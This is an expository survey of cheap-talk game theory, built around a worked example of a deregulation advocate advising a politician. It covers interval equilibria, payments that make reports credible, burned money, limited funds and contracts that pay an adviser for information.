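# Cheap talk and voluntary payments between an informed sender and an uninformed receiver in repeated interaction

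## What an informed adviser can convey by talk alone

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and that the listener cannot check. Economists study it in models with a sender and a receiver. The sender knows a fact that matters for a decision, and the receiver makes the decision without knowing it. Both care about the outcome, but their preferences differ somewhat. Examples include lobbyists and legislators, regional managers and headquarters, consultants and chief executives, and police informants and their handlers.

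Many advisers deal with the same decision maker for years, and money often passes between them under arrangements that no court would enforce. Kolotilin and Li (2021), in *Relational communication*, point out that paying a politician for favourable policy is illegal, so any understanding between her and an advocate must stay implicit and rest on their long relationship. Informants' agreements with the US Drug Enforcement Administration often leave out what they will earn, and agents have broken spoken promises, according to legal research that Sadakane (2017) cites in *Multistage Information Transmission with Voluntary Monetary Transfer*. The question is what such a pair can achieve with only talk, unenforceable payments and the prospect of meeting again.

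In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed the baseline case, a single meeting without payments. Most later theory of advice starts from their model.

### An advocate and a politician

A politician has to decide how far to loosen gun regulation. Her decision is a number d, where 0 keeps the present rules and 1 is the loosest proposal. An advocate for looser rules has polled the voters and knows the degree of deregulation, θ, that they would like best. We call θ the state, and only the advocate, who is the sender, observes it. He sends the politician a message m, which can be a number, a speech or a long report. She reads it and picks d.

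The politician wants to give voters what they want, so her payoff is −(d − θ)². It is zero when the decision matches the state and falls with the square of the miss. The advocate's payoff is −(d − θ − b)², which means that he would always like the decision to be higher than hers by a fixed amount b. This gap b is his bias. The message m appears in neither payoff, and that absence is the formal meaning of "cheap". (Kolotilin and Li, who use the gun-control case, make their advocate an ideologue who hardly cares what voters think. A constant bias is a milder conflict and easier to calculate with.)

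Before hearing anything, the politician regards every state between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She also knows b, the direction and size of the advocate's bias. Communication suffers even though she fully understands his motives.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, explains that three further features distinguish this situation from similar ones. The politician cannot promise in advance how she will respond to each message, nor can the advocate promise to follow a disclosure policy. The advocate can also send any message in any state, so a message proves nothing about the state.

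To say what will happen in such a game, theorists use a solution concept called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a plan for each player and a set of beliefs for the receiver, and it has to pass three tests:

- In every state, the sender's message is the best one for him, given how the receiver responds to each message.
- After every message, the receiver's decision is the best one for her, given what she then believes about the state.
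- Her beliefs follow from the sender's plan by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, after any message that his plan actually uses.

So neither player can gain by departing from the plan while the other follows it, and the receiver interprets messages correctly. A message's meaning depends on when the sender uses it. If the advocate says "0.7" whenever the state is above 0.3, the politician takes "0.7" to mean "above 0.3".

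Equilibria differ in how much the messages reveal. Under full separation, the sender sends a different message in each state, so the receiver learns the state exactly. Under pooling, he sends the same message in several states, so she cannot tell them apart. Babbling is the extreme case of pooling, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. A babbling equilibrium always exists, however close the two players' interests are, because the sender has no reason to make his messages informative if the receiver ignores them, and she has no reason to act on uninformative messages.

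Full separation is an equilibrium when sender and receiver want the same thing in every state. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and according to Wolitzky, the wish to understand the cases in between prompted Crawford and Sobel's work.

Talk also fails when the sender wants the same thing in every state, a point Sobel (2007) stresses in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides. A job applicant who wants the highest possible wage regardless of his ability will say whatever gets him that wage, so the employer learns nothing about his ability from what he says. The advocate can convey some information by talk because, although he wants more deregulation than the politician does, both want less of it when voters dislike it.

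### Why she cannot simply believe him

Suppose the politician took every report at face value. With b = 0.1, an advocate who sees θ = 0.4 wants d = 0.5 and can get it by reporting 0.5. This lie reduces his loss to zero, from 0.1² = 0.01 if he reported honestly. Overstating θ by 0.1 works equally well in every state up to 0.9, and above that he does best by reporting 1.

She could try to correct for this by subtracting 0.1 from whatever he reports, but he would then add 0.2. No such correction works. Under full separation, she can infer the exact state from each message, whatever code they use, and she picks the decision equal to that state. An advocate in state θ can then get his favourite decision by sending the message meant for state θ + 0.1. The same reasoning applies to any b above zero, however small, so full separation cannot be an equilibrium.

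The argument depends on the state being able to vary smoothly. Wolitzky shows this with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. An advocate in state 0 misses his favourite decision by 3/16 if he tells the truth and by only 1/16 if he claims 1/4, so he lies. If the bias is below 1/8, half the distance between neighbouring states, even the smallest lie leaves the decision further from his favourite than the truth would, so he tells the truth. A bias of 0.1 would therefore do no harm with these four states, but it does harm when he can shade his report slightly, which is usually possible when the fact in question is a quantity.

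### From exact reports to intervals

A biased sender can still credibly say that the state lies in some range, provided that the ranges have the right boundaries. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the line of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state falls in.

The number of intervals must be finite, and Sobel explains why step by step in his slides. He starts with any two decisions that the advocate can bring about in equilibrium, one lower than the other.

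1. In some state he is indifferent between the two. Call it the boundary state. His favourite decision there must lie between the two decisions.
2. In every state above the boundary he strictly prefers the higher decision, and in every state below it the lower one.
3. So when the politician hears a message that leads to the lower decision, she knows that the state is at or below the boundary, and she chooses no more than she would want at the boundary itself. By the same reasoning the higher decision is no less than she would want there.
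4. Her favourite decision at the boundary and his therefore both lie between the two decisions, and those favourites are b apart. So the two decisions are at least b apart.

Only a limited number of decisions at least b apart fit between 0 and 1. With b = 0.1, this crude count allows about ten. The boundary state can also be used to find the true number, which is much smaller.

If all states are equally likely and the politician hears only that the state lies in a certain interval, the politician's best choice is the midpoint. An advocate whose state is exactly on the boundary between two neighbouring intervals must therefore be indifferent between their midpoints. If he strictly preferred the upper one, an advocate whose state was just below the boundary would also prefer it and would falsely report the upper interval, so the arrangement would not be an equilibrium.

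Let the lower interval have length L and the upper one length U. Seen from the boundary, the lower midpoint is L/2 below and the upper midpoint U/2 above. The advocate's favourite decision is b above the boundary. It is therefore L/2 + b away from the lower midpoint and U/2 − b away from the upper one. Indifference requires these distances to be equal:

L/2 + b = U/2 − b, and so U = L + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. The extra length raises the midpoint of the upper interval enough that an advocate near the boundary no longer finds it attractive. It also makes talk more precise at the low end. An advocate of deregulation who reports that voters want very little of it is speaking against his own leaning, and the politician can infer what voters want more precisely from that report than from one saying they want a lot.

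The rest is arithmetic. With N intervals, the first of length L₁, the lengths are L₁, L₁ + 4b, L₁ + 8b and so on, and together they must make 1:

N·L₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, and so L₁ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1).

The first interval must have positive length, which gives the condition for an equilibrium with N intervals:

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

Talk can support at most N intervals, where N is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition. In closed form, N is −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, write the same condition as a series of thresholds. Two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three require one below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24. At 1/4 and above, only babbling is possible.

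A bias of 0.01, or one per cent of the range of possible decisions, allows seven intervals, and a bias of 0.001 allows twenty-two.

Little of this depends on squared losses or equally likely states. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, restate the general theorem. It requires that each player have a single favourite decision in each state, that both favourites rise with the state, and that the sender's always be higher. Under these conditions, there is a largest number N* of decisions that talk can bring about, and an equilibrium exists for every number from 1 to N*. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to a step in Crawford and Sobel's published proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

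### Example A: a bias of one tenth

Example A has b = 0.1, squared losses, and a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Three intervals are impossible because their lengths would have to be L₁, L₁ + 0.4 and L₁ + 0.8, and the added 0.4 and 0.8 already sum to 1.2, more than the total length of 1. With two intervals, the lengths are L₁ and L₁ + 0.4, which gives 0.3 and 0.7. The advocate says "low" if the state is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The politician chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high".

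The adviser has no reason to lie. In state 0.2 he wants 0.3. "Low" misses that by 0.15 and "high" by 0.35, so he says "low". In state 0.29 he wants 0.39, which "low" misses by 0.24 and "high" by 0.26, so he still says "low". In state 0.31 "high" is closer to what he wants, so he says "high".

A boundary at 0.5 would not last, although it is a more natural division. If "low" meant below 0.5 and "high" meant above, the politician would choose 0.25 or 0.75. An advocate in state 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he says "high", as does an advocate in any state above 0.4. Once the politician works this out, she takes "high" to mean above 0.4, and her decisions become 0.2 and 0.7. But given those decisions, an advocate in any state above 0.35 says "high". The boundary keeps falling, to 0.325 and then 0.3125, and converges to 0.3.

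When the politician knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L, her expected squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so each interval contributes L³/12 to her expected loss. With lengths 0.3 and 0.7, the total is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling, she faces a single interval of length 1 and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, so talk removes a little under two thirds of it.

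The advocate's expected payoff is always the politician's minus b², which is 0.01 here. Her decision is right on average given what she has heard, so he loses as much as she does from the spread of her errors, plus b² because her decision falls short of his ideal by b on average.

| What the politician learns | Her decision | Her expected payoff | His expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (babbling) | 0.5 | −0.083 | −0.093 |
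| Whether the state is below or above 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.65 | −0.031 | −0.041 |
| The exact state (talk alone cannot achieve this) | equal to the state | 0 | −0.010 |

The right-hand column shows that the advocate does not gain from his private knowledge or from the freedom to exaggerate. The average decision is 0.5 in all three rows, so on average his bias does not move policy in his direction. It only makes him hard to believe, and he bears the full loss that results. Before seeing the poll, he would bind himself to report it honestly if he could, because that would raise his payoff from −0.041 to −0.010. But the politician knows that he would want to break that promise after seeing the poll.

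The general formula, for N intervals, is

receiver's expected payoff = −1/(12N²) − b²(N² − 1)/3.

Most of the damage from a slight conflict of interest comes from the information lost because of it. When the adviser's bias b is small and the players use as many intervals as they can, the receiver's loss is roughly b/3. With a bias of 0.01, she loses about 0.0033, while the direct harm to the adviser from not getting his favourite decision is b², or 0.0001.

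### Which equilibrium to expect

Example A has two equilibria, babbling and the division at 0.3. Applied work nearly always picks the more informative one, usually on the grounds that both players prefer it. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some extra conditions that Example A meets, that before the sender learns the state, both players expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most intervals than in any other. They also showed that the receiver does better in this equilibrium as the two players' preferences grow more alike.

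The qualification "before the sender learns the state" matters because the advocate has already seen the poll when he speaks. In state 0.4 his favourite decision is 0.5, which is what babbling gives him, whereas the informative equilibrium gives him 0.65. In Example A he would prefer babbling in every state between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of all cases. Chen and colleagues find mutual benefit an unpersuasive ground for selecting an equilibrium because, whenever there are several, the sender in some states would prefer a different one.

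The standard tools for discarding implausible equilibria do not help either. They restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that nobody was supposed to send. When messages are free, any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use, so there is no unexpected message for the restrictions to apply to.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test. Suppose the sender could prove the state only when it is the lowest one. An equilibrium passes if he would then choose not to prove it. In Example A, the advocate in state 0 wants a decision of 0.1. Babbling leads to a decision of 0.5, while proving the state would lead to 0, which is much closer to what he wants, so babbling fails. The informative equilibrium leads to 0.15, which is closer still, so it passes. Under the same extra conditions as before, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

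The test has some support from behaviour. Suppose that a few senders are honest by temperament and a few receivers are credulous, or that lying leaves the liar slightly worse off. If higher states lead to higher messages and higher messages to higher decisions, then as these imperfections shrink to zero, the players end up in an equilibrium that passes the test. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It also restricts players to strategies that rise with the state or the message, and it shows that if each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest behaviour, play converges to a single informative outcome. In Example A, such adjustment moves the boundary from 0.5 down to 0.3.

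These arguments make the informative equilibrium a reasonable prediction but not a certain one. Jain and Roy, whose results depend on that equilibrium, concede that babbling cannot be excluded. Babbling remains an equilibrium after any history, so when the two players expect to meet again, the sender can credibly threaten to stop saying anything meaningful.

How much an adviser can convey by talk alone depends partly on the setting. Sadakane notes that, without payments, extra rounds of one-way talk leave the set of equilibria unchanged. Krishna and Morgan showed in 2004 that a two-way conversation can do better, because its uncertain course affects which equilibrium the players use afterwards. Talk can also convey more when the fact has more than one dimension. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller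 wants a sale and does not care which good he sells. Praise for both goods would be worthless, but he can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. The advocate cannot do the same, because the fact the politician needs has only one dimension, and that is the dimension on which they disagree.

### Two separate problems

Because the advocate may misreport, the politician has good reason to doubt him. In Example A, this doubt alone lowers each player's payoff by about 0.031 per meeting compared with the case where the politician is fully informed. The loss would vanish if the advocate could prove his claims, and a payment from him to the politician can serve as that proof.

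Proof would expose the other problem, which is that a politician who knows the state will use it for her own ends. She would choose d = θ every time, 0.1 below what the advocate wants. A decision halfway between their favourites would cut their combined loss from 0.01 to 0.005, but in a single meeting nothing commits her to it once she has seen the poll. The conflict is sharper with Kolotilin and Li's ideologue, who wants loose rules even where voters hate them. An honest report of an unfavourable poll gives her good reason to decide against him. She will hold back only if she expects enough from later meetings, and if she doesn't, the two of them together may be better off when she does not know exactly what the poll found.

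## Making a report credible by having the sender pay

In Example A, the advocate exaggerates because it costs him nothing. Now suppose he pays the politician when he sends his message, before she decides. If reports that call for looser rules come with larger payments, exaggerating costs him money, and with the right payments he prefers to tell the truth.

Economists call such a payment an interim transfer because the sender makes it after sending the message and before the receiver decides. An advocate's payment could be a campaign contribution. Kolotilin and Li also give the example of a film studio, such as Toho in its dealings with the director Akira Kurosawa. The studio has information about likely box-office revenue, the director decides how mainstream to make the film, and the studio can back its advice with a bonus or extra funding.

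In a single meeting, the politician does nothing in return for the payment, even though it resembles a bribe. She makes the decision she thinks best given what she has learned, and the payment affects that decision only by changing what she believes. In the calculations below, a payment of 0.05 lowers the advocate's payoff by 0.05 and raises the politician's by the same amount.

### The price of a higher report

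Suppose the politician believes every report r that comes with the right payment t(r), and so chooses d = r. An advocate in state θ who reports r then gets

−(r − θ − b)² − t(r).

The truth must be his best report. If he raises his report slightly above the truth, the decision moves towards his favourite and he gains at the rate 2b. The payment therefore has to rise at the rate 2b as well, which gives t(r) = 2br, plus a constant that turns out to be zero. With this schedule his payoff becomes

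−(r − θ)² − b² − 2bθ.

His report affects only the first term, and that term is the politician's own loss. He therefore reports r = θ.

In Example A the payment is 0.2 times the report. In state 0.4, an honest advocate pays 0.08 and loses another 0.01 because the decision falls short of his favourite. If he reports 0.5, he gets his favourite decision and saves that 0.01, but he pays 0.02 more. If he reports 0.3, he pays 0.02 less, but his loss from the decision rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Either lie leaves him 0.01 worse off.

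The price list is the same in every state, but the advocate's payments can still distinguish between states because a higher decision is worth more to him when the state is higher. Moving the decision from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth 0.01 to him in state 0.4 and 0.03 in state 0.5. The price of that move is 0.02, so he pays it only in state 0.5.

The constant is zero, meaning that the lowest report is free, because nobody can force the advocate to pay. If even the lowest report required a payment, the politician would still have to make some decision when an advocate paid nothing, and an advocate whose honest report would lead to that decision could get it free. If the advocate sends a high report without paying, the politician assumes that the state is 0 and decides accordingly. The advocate could have had that decision for free anyway, so he gains nothing by withholding the payment.

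Kolotilin and Li derive the schedule for general payoffs from what economists call the envelope condition. Write u(d, θ) for the sender's payoff from the decision, d(θ) for the decision that his report leads to in state θ, and V(θ) for what he has left after paying. When the state rises a little, V changes because the state matters to him directly and because he changes his report. But his report was already the best one available, so a small change in it makes no difference to his payoff at the margin. Only the direct effect remains:

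V′(θ) = ∂u/∂θ, evaluated at the decision d(θ).

Adding up these changes from state 0 gives V(θ), and the payment is the difference between u and V:

t(θ) = u(d(θ), θ) − ∫₀^θ (∂u/∂θ)(d(s), s) ds + C,

where the constant C makes the lowest payment zero. In Example A, the first term is −b² and the expression under the integral is −2b, so t(θ) = −b² + 2bθ + C. Setting C = b² gives 2bθ again. The general formula has the advantage that it still holds when decisions jump, as they do when the sender reports only an interval.

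### Other ways of dividing the states

The schedule can support many message rules besides full separation. Kolotilin and Li call a message rule monotone if each message covers either a single state or one unbroken interval of states. They prove that even when the players place no weight on the future (a discount factor of zero), equilibria can support every monotone message rule but no others. The receiver then makes the decision she prefers after each message.

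A payment can sustain the division at 0.5, which collapsed when the advocate could only talk. The politician chooses 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". When the state is 0.5, the advocate wants 0.6, so his loss is 0.35² = 0.1225 after "low" and only 0.15² = 0.0225 after "high". If he has to pay 0.1 to say "high", he is indifferent between the two messages. He strictly prefers "low" in states below 0.5 and "high" in states above it, so the boundary stays at 0.5.

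Sometimes the lower message is the one that requires a payment. If the boundary is at 0.2, the two decisions are 0.1 and 0.6, and an advocate at the boundary wants 0.3. "High" overshoots his preferred decision by more than "low" undershoots it, so "low" must cost him 0.05 to keep him indifferent. With talk alone, the boundary is at 0.3, and neither message requires a payment there.

No set of prices can sustain a message rule that is not monotone. Suppose the advocate sent one message, "extreme", for states below 1/3 and above 2/3, and reported the states in between exactly. "Extreme" would lead to a decision of 0.5. For the rule to hold in state 0.2, he would have to prefer this message, at its price, to an exact report of 0.35. But raising the decision from 0.35 to 0.5 is worth more to him in state 0.35 than in state 0.2, so he would also say "extreme" in state 0.35, where the rule requires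 an exact report.

None of this requires trust. The advocate pays before the decision because paying makes his message believable at once. Kolotilin and Li build on Jonathan Levin's 2003 theory of informal contracts, in which payments can vary only so much with private information because the agreement must enforce itself. They point out that interim payments in their own model face no such limit.

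### Returning the money in advance

The advocate does worse when he pays to make his reports credible than with talk alone, or even with babbling. The average state in Example A is 0.5, so he pays 0.1 on average and his expected payoff is −0.01 − 0.1 = −0.11, compared with −0.041 from talk alone and −0.093 from babbling. Once the politician expects payments, however, he can't simply stop paying, because she would take an unpaid report as a sign that the state is 0. Rasmusen modelled lobbying and protest as costly displays of conviction and likewise found that the possibility of such displays can leave the lobbying group worse off.

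But the sender's payments go to the politician, who receives 0.1 on average and learns the state exactly. Their payoffs sum to −0.01, compared with −0.072 under talk alone. She can share the gain by paying him a fixed sum before he sees the poll, which economists call an ex-ante transfer. If she pays 0.1, his payoff is −0.01 and hers is 0, the same as if he could commit to reporting honestly.

The refund is the same whatever the sender later reports, so it does not weaken his reason to report truthfully. He also cannot gain by keeping the refund and then paying nothing. In state 0.4, paying nothing would lead to a decision of 0 and a loss of 0.25 for him, while the honest report gives him a total loss of 0.09.

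The receiver agrees to pay the refund upfront because the advocate would babble if she refused. Babbling would give her −0.083, while honest reports that the advocate pays to make give her 0.1 before any refund, so she would refund up to about 0.183. The threat is credible even if the two never meet again, because babbling is an equilibrium for the rest of the current meeting. The advocate would also be willing to carry it out, since he prefers babbling to reporting honestly without a refund.

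The refund would still work if a refusal led to ordinary talk instead of babbling, as it might, since the two-interval talk equilibrium is better for both of them. She would then get −0.031 after a refusal, and would still pay up to about 0.131. He would need at least 0.069 to do as well as he does from talk. An upfront payment of 0.1 lies in the middle of that range.

The order of payments matters. In Example A, the receiver refunds the sender 0.1 and he pays her 0.2θ, so she owes him the difference whenever the state is below 0.5. They could not wait to settle that difference until after his report, because in a single meeting she would have no reason to pay once she knew the state.

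Kolotilin and Li conclude that the sender can commit to any monotone message rule without making the pair worse off. Theories of Bayesian persuasion assume that a sender chooses a disclosure policy in advance and has to follow it, whereas in Kolotilin and Li's model this commitment comes from voluntary payments. Full separation is not always the best rule for the pair.

### When the money is destroyed

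The idea that a sender can make a report credible by spending money is older than the idea of paying it to the receiver. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) added purely wasteful spending to Crawford and Sobel's model. "Burned money" means any visible loss that a sender imposes on himself. *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning* (Karamychev and Visser, 2016) gives the examples of brand advertising, a lobbyist who goes out of his way to reach a member of parliament, and a political prisoner on hunger strike.

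The sender cares only about how much he gives up, so the same payment schedule works whether the money goes to the receiver or is burned. Geffner (2026) points out in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* that transfers cancel out when the two players' payoffs are added, whereas burning money lowers the total.

| Example A | Politician | Advocate | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
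| Babbling | −0.083 | −0.093 | −0.177 |
| Talk alone | −0.031 | −0.041 | −0.072 |
| Exact reports, money burned | 0 | −0.110 | −0.110 |
| Exact reports, money paid to her | 0.100 | −0.110 | −0.010 |
| The same, with 0.1 paid to him upfront | 0 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

If the advocate has to burn the money, exact reports leave the pair worse off than talk alone. The politician could not compensate him for his loss, because exact information is worth at most 0.083 to her and costs him 0.1 on average.

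A sender can combine cheap talk with burning money. Austen-Smith and Banks showed how to add to a talk equilibrium a range of high states that the sender reveals exactly by burning money. In Example A, the advocate could say "low" for free in states below 0.3 and report higher states exactly. He would burn 0.0525 in state 0.3, which makes him indifferent there between saying "low" and reporting the state exactly, and then 0.2 more for each unit by which the state exceeds 0.3. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their main proof. Their claim that the number of talk messages stays the same needs an extra condition, which Example A meets. Without that condition, Kartik could add the exact reports only by dropping one talk message. With or without it, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals every state exactly.

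Kartik also showed that burning money does not make talk itself more credible. Apart from knife-edge cases, two messages sent with the same payment can lead to different decisions only if talk could already convey something without money. With a bias of 0.3, for instance, talk alone conveys nothing. An advocate can still reveal the state by burning 0.6θ, but the payment then conveys all the information.

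#### Why the sender would rather be vague

Karamychev and Visser proved that, when the receiver has squared losses, full separation is never the equilibrium the sender prefers before he learns the state. Example A illustrates their reason. Suppose the advocate starts from exact reports and then merges all states between 0.4 and 0.6 into one message, which leads to a decision of 0.5. If he burns 0.09 with this message, his payoff in states 0.4 and 0.6 is the same as before, so the amounts he burns with all other reports can stay the same. Between those two states he does better, because on average he burns 0.01 less than with exact reports, while the less precise decisions lower his payoff by only 0.0033.

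The same reasoning applies to any range of states that he reveals exactly, so in this setting he does best by pooling everywhere. But as the intervals get longer, the schedule eventually requires a negative payment somewhere, and he has to raise all the payments to avoid it. With equally likely states and squared losses, Karamychev and Visser find that burning money cannot improve on the best talk equilibrium if the bias exceeds 1/22, or about 0.045. The advocate in Example A would therefore burn nothing.

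With a smaller bias, burning money sometimes helps the sender, mostly when talk alone can almost support another interval. For a bias of 0.042, talk alone supports three intervals, with boundaries at 0.165 and 0.499, and almost supports a fourth. With burning, the sender's best equilibrium has four intervals, with boundaries at 0.066, 0.176 and 0.504. He burns about 0.0055 in the second interval and nothing in the others, and his expected loss falls only slightly, from about 0.0157 to 0.0156.

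When the sender burns money, the receiver bears none of the cost and always prefers full separation, so the two disagree about how much information the sender should reveal. If the sender pays the receiver instead, upfront payments can divide the gains in any way that gives each player at least the minimum they would accept, and Kolotilin and Li find that all optimal equilibria involve the same communication.

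Karamychev and Visser also describe a case in which the sender wants to reveal everything. Suppose the receiver suffers a large extra loss whenever her decision turns out higher than the state, as an official might when caught unprepared. After a vague message, she chooses the lowest decision consistent with it. Vagueness then hurts the sender too, so he prefers to burn money and report the state exactly.

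#### Senders who want the same thing in every state

Burning money is least useful to a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state. Suppose a seller gains 1 from a sale whether or not his product is good, and a buyer buys only if she thinks the chance that it is good is at least 0.5. She initially puts that chance at 0.3. The seller can prove quality by burning 1 whenever the product is good, but that uses up his whole gain. No other burning schedule makes him better off. At least one of his messages must leave the buyer unconvinced and earn him nothing. Because he ranks his options the same way in every state, no other message he uses can leave him with more.

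*Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) also finds that burning money can persuade such a buyer where talk cannot, but never leaves the sender better off than the best talk equilibrium. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (Liu and Yu, 2024) shows that this result changes if the seller, before learning the quality, can hand control of the burning to a mediator. The mediator turns the seller's report into a message to the buyer and, for some reports, destroys a sum of the seller's money that he can no longer withhold. If the seller can afford to lose up to 2, his expected payoff in this example rises from 0 to about 0.27. With unlimited funds, it approaches 0.43.

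Geffner studies promises of payment that a court can enforce because it can check the facts afterwards. For example, a shopkeeper can promise a refund if the product proves defective, and if he is honest about its quality, he never has to pay it. In Kolotilin and Li's model, by contrast, the receiver never learns the state, so the sender has to pay for his high reports even when they are true. Geffner also shows that when both sides choose their binding promises simultaneously, they can end up with a lower joint payoff than in any equilibrium without promises.

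### When the sender has little money

Exact reporting in Example A requires the advocate to be able to pay 0.2 if the state is 1. If he has less, he cannot credibly report every high state.

Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, a longer version of his note, worked out what happens then. He considered equilibria in which the sender never pays less in a higher state and the receiver never takes a larger payment as a sign of a lower state. He also required the receiver to attribute an unexpected payment to the senders who would gain most from making it. Under these conditions, the sender proves the state, when it is low, by paying according to the usual schedule. Above some cutoff, he pays everything he has, and only his words can distinguish one high state from another. Kartik analyzed burned money, but the sender's incentives are the same when he pays the receiver.

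Suppose the advocate has 0.0875. The cutoff is then 0.4:

- Below 0.4 he reports the state exactly and pays 0.2 times the state, which comes to at most 0.08.
- Between 0.4 and 0.5 he pays 0.0875 and says "fairly high". The politician chooses 0.45.
- Above 0.5 he also pays 0.0875 but says "very high". She chooses 0.75.

In state 0.4, the sender is indifferent between an exact report and "fairly high". The exact report requires a payment of 0.08 and leaves him with a loss of 0.01 from the decision, while "fairly high" requires 0.0875 and leaves a loss of 0.0025, so both total 0.09. The reports on either side of 0.5 require the same payment because the upper interval is longer than the lower one by four times the bias, as under talk alone. The politician's expected loss from imprecise information is 0.0105, about a third of what it is under talk alone.

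When the advocate has 0.0075 or less, payments no longer separate any states in this kind of equilibrium. He hands over all he has whatever the poll found, and she again learns from his words only whether the state is below or above 0.3. More generally, Kartik proved that as the sender's funds shrink to zero, every equilibrium approaches one that talk alone could support, as Austen-Smith and Banks had conjectured. Under the conditions above and a standard regularity condition, it approaches the one with the most intervals. This is another reason to expect the informative equilibrium when advisers have almost no money.

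The upfront payment can supply some of the missing funds. An advocate with no money needs an advance of 0.2 to be able to prove every state. The politician would refuse to advance that much, because she would expect to get back only 0.1 of it, which would leave her at −0.1, worse off than under babbling. But she would gain from advancing him 0.17, which would let him report every state below 0.8 exactly and pool the rest.

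### When two reports cost the same

In Example A with ample funds, the advocate always pays more in higher states, so the politician could work out the state from the payment alone. Kolotilin and Li note that this changes when the sender wants a higher decision than the receiver in some states and a lower one in others.

A cautious adviser wants policy to move only half as far from the midpoint, 0.5, as voters want. His favourite decision is 0.35 in state 0.2 and 0.65 in state 0.8. He is tempted to overstate low states and understate high ones, so reports near the middle must carry high payments. The envelope condition gives a payment of θ/2 − θ²/2 for a report of θ, which is zero at 0 and 1 and peaks at 0.125 when θ is 0.5.

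The sender pays 0.08 whether he reports 0.2 or 0.8, so the politician cannot tell from the payment alone which state has occurred. His message can tell her, because he would not want her to mistake either state for the other. If he claimed 0.8 when the state was 0.2, he would pay the same amount and get a decision 0.45 away from his favourite instead of 0.15.

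## Paying the sender for reports, with and without a contract

Police informants, consultants and investment banks expect to be paid for what they know, and many could not afford to pay anyone to believe them. Suppose that only the politician can pay, so she cannot charge the advocate anything, no matter what he reports. Economists call this restriction limited liability.

The receiver has to reward the reports that the sender least wants to make. He already gains when she believes that voters want looser rules, so paying him to say so would only encourage him to exaggerate. Paying him to admit that voters want little change counters that incentive.

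### A contract that rewards unwelcome news

In Krishna and Morgan's (2008) *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, the receiver signs a court-enforceable contract that pays the sender according to his message but leaves the decision to her. The payment can equally well depend on her decision, since his advice determines what she decides. The 2004 working paper of the same title gives the example of an investment bank whose fee depends on the deal that the chief executive makes. The contracted payment cannot depend on the state itself, because a court may be unable to establish the state even afterwards.

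Suppose the contract pays t(r) for a report r, and the politician believes the report and chooses d = r. An advocate in state θ then gets

−(r − θ − b)² + t(r).

If he raises his report slightly above the truth, he gains at the rate 2b from the decision, as he did when he was the one paying. The payment therefore has to fall at the rate 2b as the report rises. The cheapest schedule that does this without ever asking him for money is

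t(r) = 2b(1 − r).

In Example A, she pays 0.2 for a report of 0, 0.12 for a report of 0.4, and nothing for a report of 1. As before, overstating or understating the state by 0.1 leaves him 0.01 worse off than reporting it truthfully.

This schedule adds a flat fee of 0.2 to the one from the previous section, so the advocate receives 0.2 − 0.2θ instead of paying 0.2θ. The fee does not affect what he reports, but limited liability requires it to be at least 0.2, because with a smaller fee he would owe money in the highest states.

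The politician pays an average fee of 0.1 for honesty, so her payoff is −0.1, which is worse than with talk alone (−0.031) or even babbling (−0.083). The advocate's average payoff is 0.09, compared with −0.041 from talk. Economists call this excess an information rent. He earns it because she has to pay him not to exploit what he knows. She could recover it by charging him before he saw the poll, but limited liability rules that out.

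### Why she should not buy every report

Krishna and Morgan prove that a contract for full revelation is always feasible but never optimal for the receiver. They start from such a contract and show that the receiver gains by giving up a little information about the highest states. The proof does not require squared losses or equally likely states.

In Example A, suppose the receiver stops paying for reports above 0.9. In those states the advocate says only "above 0.9", and she chooses 0.95. An advocate in state 0.9 wants a decision of 1. The free message leads to a decision 0.05 below that, and an exact report leads to one 0.1 below it, so she has to pay him only 0.0075 for the exact report, instead of the 0.02 she would pay under the full contract. The payments for all lower states start from that amount, so each also falls by 0.0125. On average she saves about 0.012 and loses less than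 0.0001 in precision.

The saving is roughly proportional to the length of the range she leaves vague, while the loss from imprecision grows with the cube of that length. The saving is therefore larger when the range is short enough, so some vagueness at the top is always worthwhile.

Krishna and Morgan find that, with equally likely states, quadratic losses and players who value money alike, the best contract pays the sender for exact reports in all states below some cutoff a. Above a, the receiver pays nothing and the sender reveals only which interval contains the state, as in ordinary cheap talk.

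When the bias b is small, paying for exact reports below a cutoff a costs the politician about ba² on average, because she pays with probability a and the average payment is about ba. Above a, she relies on talk and loses about b(1 − a)²/3 from imprecision, by the same approximation that gave b/3 for the whole range. The sum is smallest at a = 1/4, where it equals b/4. Krishna and Morgan prove that the optimal cutoff never exceeds 1/4, whatever the bias.

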